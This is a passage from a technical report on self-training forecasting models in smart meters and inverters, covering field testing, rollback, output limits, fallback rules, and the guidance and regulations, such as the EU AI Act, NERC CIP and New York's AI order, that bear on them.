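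The benefit of removing the error caused by a common model depends on how much of the correlation that model accounts for. If a correlation of 0.1 consists of 0.08 from the weather and 0.02 from the common model, removing the model's part lowers the fleet total from 32 to 28 MW. If 0.02 came from the weather and 0.08 from the model, the total would fall to 14 MW. The first split seems more likely for solar forecasts and for homes with electric heating, because weather drives both. No published study appears to have measured the correlation for models trained on meters, although Huang's data from six neighbouring homes would allow a first estimate.

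Local training therefore offers some protection against a faulty model release, but little against forecast errors caused by conditions that affect many meters at once, such as cloudy weather on a Monday. A utility that trains its models centrally could get much of the same protection by releasing each new model to a few thousand meters first.

### Forecasts overtaken by events

In spring 2020, governments ordered lockdowns against COVID-19, and offices, schools and factories closed within days. Electricity demand fell by a tenth or more in many countries, and weekday demand began to resemble Sunday demand. Models that used the calendar as an input still forecast normal weekdays, so forecasts for whole countries were too high. In many homes, daytime use rose because people were there all day, and a fleet of household models would have forecast too little demand in the same weeks, all for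 that reason.

A persistence baseline, which repeats recent days, would have adapted within a week. The trained models needed new data or a manual correction. Engineers at system operators could make that correction because they knew why demand had changed, but a meter doesn't receive that information.

The most recent large case is from January 2026, when Winter Storm Fern brought heavy snow and then extreme cold to PJM's area. On 22 January, PJM forecast a peak of about 147 GW for the morning of 27 January, which would have been a winter record. PJM's *January Cold Weather Operations* (2026) puts the highest load of the event at 140 GW, two days later, so the forecast was at least 7 GW, or 5%, too high. *System Operations Report* (Smith and Kimmel, 2026) gives an average hourly error of 1.73% for that January, though PJM made the 147 GW forecast five days ahead.

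PJM's figure was reasonable. The previous winter record was 144 GW, demand had since grown by about 2 GW, and the colder morning in the weather forecast was expected to add another 2 GW. But the effective temperature, which includes wind chill, turned out 6°F warmer than forecast, and similar errors continued all week. The problem was a wrong input rather than a stale model, so retraining would not have corrected it.

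The second cause, which is closer to drift, was that schools and government offices stayed closed. The growth of remote work has made such closures more common. PJM has to publish its day-ahead forecast by 13:00, but schools announce closures between 22:00 and 05:00, before the morning peak of 07:00 to 09:00. PJM receives no closure data in a common format and is still looking for ways to account for closures.

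Edge devices might help here. By 06:00, a school's own meter would show that the building had not started its normal day, and a forecast that used the reading could correct the expected peak. This requires fresh readings and on-device inference but no retraining. The correction would still have come too late to change the largest cost decisions, because PJM had to commit gas plants by 09:00 on 23 January for the period up to 27 January.

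The forecast was only one reason the event was expensive. *Winter Storm Fern* (Romero Luna, 2026), a presentation by PJM's independent market monitor, puts uplift at $805 million for the ten days from 24 January, or about $27 per megawatt-hour of energy used. Uplift pays generators for costs that market prices don't cover. Gas prices above $100 per million British thermal units, many times their usual level, also raised uplift, as did PJM's decision to schedule plants early in case they failed to start in the cold.

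Early scheduling also had a benefit. Romero Luna credits PJM's cautious approach since Winter Storm Elliott in 2022 with cutting fuel-related plant outages from about 9,500 MW at the peak of that storm to 1,600 MW at the peak of Fern. The 7 GW over-forecast cost money, but an error of the same size in the other direction on the coldest morning could have left people without heating. Geng and Gu attribute California's rolling blackouts of August 2020, the largest there since 2001, to a miscalculation of the balance between generation and demand.

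### Incidents traced to on-device training

No public report appears to trace a grid incident to a model trained on an edge device. This is weak evidence of safety, because hardly any such models are in service. The Swiss and American cases involved central forecasts, and lockdowns would have caused forecast errors in any model, wherever it was trained.

Small incidents would also be hard to trace. Wheeler and colleagues note that utilities typically replace a distribution transformer only after it fails, and a repair crew would record an overload without checking whether a forecast had missed it. To link the overload to a forecast, an investigator would need the model's version at the time, its forecast, the controller's decision and the readings the model last trained on. An expert quoted by Wilden said that most utilities could not reconstruct an AI system's decisions. A meter that overwrites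 its parameters every night makes this harder, because the model that missed the overload may no longer exist by the time the transformer fails.

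## Testing, reversing and overriding updates in the field

When devices train their own models, nobody can approve a million versions one at a time. Engineers can instead test the program that accepts or rejects each new version and set limits that apply whichever version is running. Whether anyone can vouch for a model that keeps changing depends on how many bad updates these two safeguards stop.

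### From candidate to working model

A cautious update would follow these steps. The figures are for the 4,385-parameter LSTM from the memory example, with parameters stored as 32-bit numbers, in a home with readings every 15 minutes.

| Step | Cost on the device | Bad updates it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Train a candidate in separate memory | 44–79 KB of working memory after the savings described earlier; minutes to hours of processor time | All of them, since training checks nothing |
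| Look for invalid numbers and impossible forecasts | Under a second | Any model that is plausible but wrong |
| Test on stored days from other seasons | 58 KB of flash for 50 days | Errors in conditions that the stored days don't include |
| Run the candidate beside the current model for 28 days | 1.5 KB of log a day | Forgotten seasons; faults present in both training and test readings |
| Accept the candidate only if it beats the current model and the persistence baseline | Almost nothing | A few candidates that win by luck |
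| Save the new version and keep the old ones | 17.5 KB per version | Not a test, but makes rollback possible |
| Watch the errors and roll back if they grow | One extra model run per forecast | Small losses; errors in rare conditions |

The sequence combines ordinary software practice with the statistics of forecasting. Huang's experiment did not try it out.

Testing each update on stored days guards against forgetting. Each test day requires 288 readings, from that day and the two before it, so fifty test days, including cold spells and holidays, take up about 58 KB. The better graph network made 1,800 forecasts a second on Huang's meter, and at that speed the whole test would take under three seconds. But if the household has replaced its gas boiler with a heat pump since last January, a good model will fail on last January's readings, so the device needs a way to discard old test days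 after a known change.

During the 28 days, the candidate makes forecasts that the device records but does not use. Engineers call this shadow mode. At the end, the device could simply accept the candidate if its average error is lower. A stricter rule also requires the gain to be larger than chance would explain:

$$\bar{d} + 1.64\,\frac{s}{\sqrt{n}} < 0 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \bar{E}_{\text{candidate}} < \bar{E}_{\text{baseline}}$$

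Here $\bar{d}$ is the candidate's average daily error minus the current model's, *s* is the day-to-day standard deviation of that difference, *n* is the number of days and $\bar{E}$ is the average error of the candidate or the baseline. With the factor 1.64, a candidate exactly as good as the current model passes the first test only 5% of the time. If the standard deviation is 0.03 kW over 28 days, the candidate's average error must be at least 0.009 kW lower than the current model's, or about 3% of an error of 0.30 kW. The table shows how often each rule accepts a candidate, ignoring the baseline.

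| Candidate's true error compared with the current model | Accept if the score is better | Accept only if clearly better |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 kW worse | 4% | 0.03% |
| The same | 50% | 5% |
| 0.01 kW better | 96% | 55% |
| 0.02 kW better | Almost 100% | 97% |

If 100,000 meters each trained a candidate that was 0.01 kW worse, the simple rule would accept about 3,900 of them and the strict rule about 30. The strict rule also rejects almost half of the candidates that are 0.01 kW better. This is acceptable because a home loses little by missing a 3% improvement, and a large improvement still passes. After a family buys a car charger, a new model might cut the error from 0.80 to 0.40 kW, and a few days would be enough to show it. The device could end the test early in such cases, but it would need a much larger margin to do so, because applying the 5% rule every day and accepting the first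 pass would let through far more than 5% of useless candidates.

Comparing models with the persistence baseline screens out those not worth running. The model in the Mexican sensor box would have failed this test, even though daily updates slightly improved it.

Shadow mode limits how often a device can retrain. With a 28-day test and a one-day wait for the last score, a candidate trained on 1 March can take over on 30 March at the earliest. A device that adjusts its parameters every night can't test each version this way, because the next version replaces it a day later. Engineers can instead test the updating process. The device runs a self-updating copy in shadow mode beside a frozen one and lets the self-updating copy take over only if it does better over the 28 days. A better result is evidence that the updates help on average, but it doesn't show that any single future update will help.

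### Watching and rolling back

After the switch, the old model keeps running in shadow mode so the device can compare the two. The device could roll back if the new model's average error over a week is at least 0.034 kW higher than the old one's, which is three standard errors. If the daily differences are independent, the device would roll back a model that is 0.05 kW worse in its first week about 92% of the time, and one that is 0.01 kW worse less than 2% of the time.

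In a fleet of a million meters, the same rule would raise about 1,350 false alarms a week. If 1,000 meters had a model that was 0.05 kW worse, about 920 would also raise an alarm, so fewer than half of all alarms would be real. A false alarm does almost no harm if the device just returns to last month's model, so rollback can be automatic. Sending a technician to each of the 2,270 meters would be wasteful.

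The saved version must include the scale used for the model's inputs as well as its parameters. Models usually work with scaled readings, for example the load divided by the highest load in the training data. Suppose that highest load was 5 kW before the family bought a charger and 12 kW afterwards. If the device restores the old parameters but keeps the new scale, a load of 3 kW enters the old model as 0.25 instead of 0.6, and the model will perform worse than it did before the update. The device also has to set aside the readings that produced the bad update.

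Keeping only one old version of the model does not protect a device against gradual degradation. Suppose the device accepts any candidate whose error is no more than 1% higher than its predecessor's, to allow for noise. After 24 monthly updates, each within the tolerance, the error could be 27% higher than at the start, and the previous version would be almost as bad as the current one. Keeping the utility's original model as a third version solves this, because the device can compare every candidate with a model that never changes. Three versions take up about 53 KB, which is negligible on Huang's meter but about 5% of the flash on a microcontroller with 1 MB.

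A utility can also order a rollback. The old version is already on the device, so the order takes only a few bytes, much less than sending a replacement. The device must still be able to receive messages, though, and the failed update to Plano's water meters shows that this is not guaranteed. Rollback also doesn't help if the home has changed, because the old model would be out of date.

### Output limits and fallback

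Checks on past errors can't catch every failure, so the device also needs limits on what a model may do at any moment. The simplest are physical limits: a solar forecast can't be negative or exceed the system's capacity, and a home with a 100-amp main fuse at 230 volts can't draw more than about 23 kW for long. Enforcing these limits takes almost no computation and stops absurd values, but a forecast can be badly wrong and still look reasonable. In the transformer example, the stale model forecast 330 kW when the load reached 400 kW, and no plausible limit would have excluded 330 kW.

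For direct control, engineers can let the model adjust a fixed rule instead of replacing it:

$$u = \min\big(\max(u_{\text{model}},\; u_{\text{rule}} - \Delta),\; u_{\text{rule}} + \Delta\big)$$

Here $u_{\text{rule}}$ is the value from the fixed rule, $u_{\text{model}}$ is the model's output, $u$ is the value the device uses and Δ is the largest allowed departure from the rule. For example, the inverter rule calls for absorbing 6 kilovars of reactive power at 231 V. With Δ set to 2 kilovars, the inverter will still absorb 4 kilovars if a bad update changes the model's output to delivering 12 kilovars. On a line with a reactance of 0.1 ohms, the limit cuts the resulting voltage error from about 7.8 V to 0.9 V.

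The limit is less effective for a group of devices. If 20 inverters share the whole line and all err by 2 kilovars in the same direction, the voltage is off by about 17 V. To keep the group's error below 2 V, each inverter could depart from the rule by only about 0.23 kilovars, or 2% of its range, which would leave the model little to contribute. Engineers therefore have to set Δ for the worst common-cause error on the line, so they need to know how many devices share it.

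Fallback replaces the model altogether with a simple rule or fixed setting. The device switches to it when the model is missing, returns invalid numbers, keeps hitting its limits or does worse than the baseline for a week. The natural fallback is persistence for a forecast and the fixed voltage rule for an inverter.

A fallback can also act on measurements, even if nobody suspects the model is wrong. At the transformer with a limit of 380 kW, a second rule could slow the car chargers whenever the measured load passes 370 kW, whatever the forecast. Slowing the ten new chargers would then bring the load back to the limit. Because a transformer heats up over hours, a few minutes above the limit do little damage. This doesn't work for a battery that should have charged overnight, because by the time the evening measurement shows the mistake, the battery has no energy to discharge.

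A device whose model is about as good as the fallback baseline may switch back and forth every few days, so the model should have to perform well for, say, two weeks before the device returns to it. If a cold spell makes 100,000 meters fall back on the same evening, they will all change their behaviour at once. A random delay of up to an hour would make the change more gradual. Because the fallback rarely runs, a wrong setting in it could go unnoticed for years unless the device tests it for a few hours now and then.

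The larger problem is that the grid may come to depend on the model, because falling back to a simple rule is safe only if the grid can manage without the model. A utility that trusts the model to manage charging may postpone a transformer upgrade, and the simple rule may then no longer be enough on the coldest evening.

### The agencies' guidance

*Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, published on 3 December 2025, gives owners of critical infrastructure non-binding advice on such safeguards. Operational technology means the computers that monitor and control physical equipment. The American cybersecurity agency, CISA, and its Australian counterpart, ASD's ACSC, issued the guidance with two other American agencies and agencies from Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom.

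In a table of examples, the agencies describe AI in local controllers as lightweight, pre-trained models that some modern controllers run to detect anomalies, balance loads or maintain a safe state, which is on-device inference. Their table does not mention controllers that train their own models, but its examples are not a list of what the agencies permit. The table below compares their main recommendations with on-device training.

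| Recommendation | How on-device training fits |
|---|---|
| Test on separate equipment first, and move to live systems only after sufficient testing | Fits for the training program; each later version first exists on the live device |
| Update models regularly and refine them with new data | Fits well |
| Refine and validate models in simulation before deployment | Conflicts, unless the device can run a substitute test |
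| Keep a known good state and restore it from backup when needed | Fits, if the device keeps the original model |
| Set thresholds for returning to non-AI systems | Fits |
| List all AI components and log their inputs and outputs | Possible, but the list changes with every update |
| Limit active control by AI without a human in the loop | Fits forecasts that advise a person; conflicts with a device that acts alone |
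| Send data out of the control network without lasting inbound access | Fits, since the readings stay put; a remote rollback still needs an inbound command |

The agencies want owners to keep models up to date and to validate them before use. Owners can do both with central training. A device that trains itself can easily keep its model up to date, but the model is validated before use only if shadow mode counts as validation.

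Supporters of local learning can reasonably argue that a candidate in shadow mode controls nothing, so the device is in effect testing it off the live system, and on the actual home instead of a simulated one. If the candidate passes, it works within fixed limits, and a simple rule takes over if it fails. The agencies themselves ask for failsafe mechanisms that return a process to traditional automation or manual operation. Where AI is actively changing control logic, they recommend safety thresholds, readings from other sensors and points at which a person can step in, rather than telling owners to avoid such systems. On this reading, owners can validate the learning procedure, the limits and the fallback in simulation and leave the parameters free to change.

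The answer is convincing for forecasts that advise a person, and for control where Δ is small and the fallback is good enough on its own. It is less convincing when the model has real authority over equipment, because shadow mode covers only the past month's weather and habits, while a simulation can include an ice storm or a week of school closures. Engineers could narrow this gap by sending each device a set of artificial test days, but they would have to update the set as the home changes.

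The agencies also advise owners to check whether an established capability already meets their needs before choosing a more complex AI system. This is another reason to try central training first.

There are also recommendations to keep the data local. CISA and ASD's ACSC warn that collecting operational data in one place gives attackers a more useful target, and that a model can retain short-lived measurements in statistical form after training on them. A utility that collects every home's model parameters as a backup may therefore collect some of the private information that local training was meant to protect.

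### An inventory of a million models

Under central training, a utility's inventory can be one line, such as "model version 14, released in March, installed in 996,000 meters". If a million meters instead retrain themselves monthly, they produce 12 million new versions a year. Wilden's expert doubted that utilities could reconstruct AI decisions. That is only one person's remark, but it concerned systems that utilities run today, mostly in offices and control rooms, where record-keeping is far easier than in meters.

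Each meter could report a short record after every update:

- a fingerprint of the new parameters, which is a number that changes if any parameter changes;
- the versions of the training program and its settings;
- the dates of the first and last training reading;
- the errors of the candidate, the old model and the baseline;
- whether the model or the fallback is now in use.

Each meter's monthly record would take up about 64 bytes, or 64 MB a month for a million meters, which any utility could store. An operator could use the records to see which meters run which version and where updates are failing. They would also reveal patterns that suggest a common cause, such as 30,000 meters rejecting their candidate models on the same night. They would not show why a model made a particular forecast.

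To explain a forecast, an investigator needs the model's parameters, its inputs and the action that followed. Logging one reading, one forecast and one control value every 15 minutes takes about 1.2 KB a day, or about 210 KB over six months. Six monthly versions of the parameters need 105 KB, and 180 nightly versions need 3.2 MB, which fits on a Linux meter but not on a microcontroller with 1 MB of flash. A meter that uploaded every monthly version would send about 210 KB a year, roughly 1.5 times as much data as the readings.

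Alternatively, a utility that has the same readings, program, settings and random starting values can repeat the training on a server and compare the fingerprints. The arithmetic has to match exactly, down to the order in which the processor adds numbers. The PC and the meter in Huang's experiment gave close but not identical errors, so a utility would probably have to imitate the meter's processor on the server. This audit works only if the utility has the readings, in which case it could have trained the model centrally. Where the readings stay in the home for privacy, the auditor depends on logs that the device keeps about itself.

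A utility could inspect a sample instead. If half a percent of a million models are bad, a random sample of 1,000 has a 99.3% chance of including at least one. If the problem affects only one home in 2,000, perhaps those with both a heat pump and an old inverter, there is a 61% chance that a sample of the same size includes none of them. The utility therefore needs to know which homes have unusual equipment and include enough of them in the sample.

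New York's Public Service Commission ordered electric, gas and water utilities on 17 September 2026 to list every use of AI in their operations within 60 days, an early example of what regulators ask for. Utilities must also disclose their policies and procedures, which the Commission will compare with common governance frameworks, according to Walton's article, reprinted in Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector*. The News International's *New York now requires utilities to report their AI use* (2026) adds that the utilities will have to report twice a year.

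The Commission's definition of an AI system covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that people set, including a small forecasting model in a meter. But the order asks for an inventory of uses, so a utility could enter "load forecasting on meters" once, whether the meters share one model or each has its own. For devices that train themselves, the Commission would learn more from the share of meters in fallback, the number of rollbacks and the version of the training program. A report every six months would also miss most of the versions that a nightly training schedule produces. The order is still useful, because the Commission named "functional brittleness" among its concerns, and a utility that must describe its procedures will have to decide who is responsible for an update that nobody approved.

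### The legal rules

In the European Union, the strictest duties under the AI Act depend on what a model is for. Annex III lists AI systems that serve as safety components in the supply of electricity as high-risk. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, defines a safety component as one intended to prevent or reduce risks to the health and safety of persons or property, or one whose failure endangers them. It excludes systems used only for non-safety purposes, such as performance optimisation, automation or convenience, unless a failure would endanger health and safety.

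A model that charges a home battery when power is cheap is therefore probably outside the high-risk group, but a nearly identical model that slows car chargers to keep a transformer from overheating may be inside it, because its purpose is to protect property. A fuse and a measured limit that work without the model make it harder to argue that a failure would endanger anyone, but they don't change the provider's declared purpose. This is an interpretation of a definition that is only a few months old.

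The Act also treats some AI systems as high-risk because of the product they are in. Its product list includes radio equipment, and most smart meters contain a radio. The amendment excludes many meters from this rule, because a product no longer counts if it needs outside assessment solely for risks, such as radio interference, that do not affect health and safety.

The Act allows high-risk systems to continue learning in service. Article 43 requires a new assessment after a substantial modification, but exempts changes that the provider determined in advance and documented at the first assessment. A provider using bounded local learning could therefore have the training program, acceptance test and output limits assessed once, then update the model within those bounds without a new assessment. For electricity systems, the provider carries out the assessment itself, without an outside body.

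Article 15 also requires eliminating or reducing feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence the inputs for future operation. The battery controller that lowered its own peak forecast created a loop of roughly this kind. Other articles require automatic logs, which providers and users must keep for at least six months. A meter that overwrites its parameters every night could meet this requirement and still leave an investigator unable to repeat a forecast. The July amendment left Article 15 and the exemption in Article 43 unchanged.

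These duties are not yet in force. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a guide to the amendment, explains that the amendment moved the start for Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in regulated products, the new date is 2 August 2028. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), last updated in October 2026, the standards bodies missed two deadlines and have published only one technical standard, on quality management. Providers therefore don't yet have a harmonised standard for testing a system that keeps learning.

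Europe's metering rules are older and more specific. The Measuring Instruments Directive of 2014 requires manufacturers to identify and secure the software critical for measurement, and other software on the same meter must not influence it inadmissibly. A software guide from WELMEC, a cooperation of European metrology authorities, explains how to separate the two. If they are properly separated, a utility can change the other software without renewing the meter's approval. A forecasting model would be part of that other software, so it could retrain freely as long as it never changes the billing registers.

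Even if the model and the billing code are in separate files, a training run can disturb the measurement by filling the memory or delaying sampling. A manufacturer would have to show that metering keeps its share of the processor while the model trains.

In the United States, the standard IEEE 1547 specifies how inverters must respond to voltage, and laboratories test each type of inverter against it. The standard allows a range of settings for the voltage rule, and the utility normally specifies which to use. With the utility's permission, a model could choose settings within that range and keep the inverter within the behaviour the laboratory had tested, but a model that replaced the rule would be much harder to certify.

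North America's main change-control rules for the grid are the critical infrastructure protection (CIP) standards of NERC, the continent's electric reliability organisation. CIP-010 requires owners of high- and medium-impact systems to authorise and document changes to firmware and software, and to test changes to high-impact systems beforehand. A model that retrained every night would fit this process badly, because each new set of parameters might need its own authorisation and documentation unless the owner could get the training program approved as a single change.

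The conflict seldom arises in practice because these standards protect the bulk power system, which generally means equipment at 100 kV and above. American law excludes local distribution from NERC's mandatory standards, and nearly all meters, feeder terminals and home inverters are part of local distribution. The exceptions include automatic systems that can shed 300 MW or more of load under a required emergency programme. A fleet of 100,000 home batteries of 5 kW each could shift 500 MW, but it would not normally fall under that provision if it followed meter forecasts to save its owners money. Oversight of its updates would fall mainly to state commissions such as New York's.
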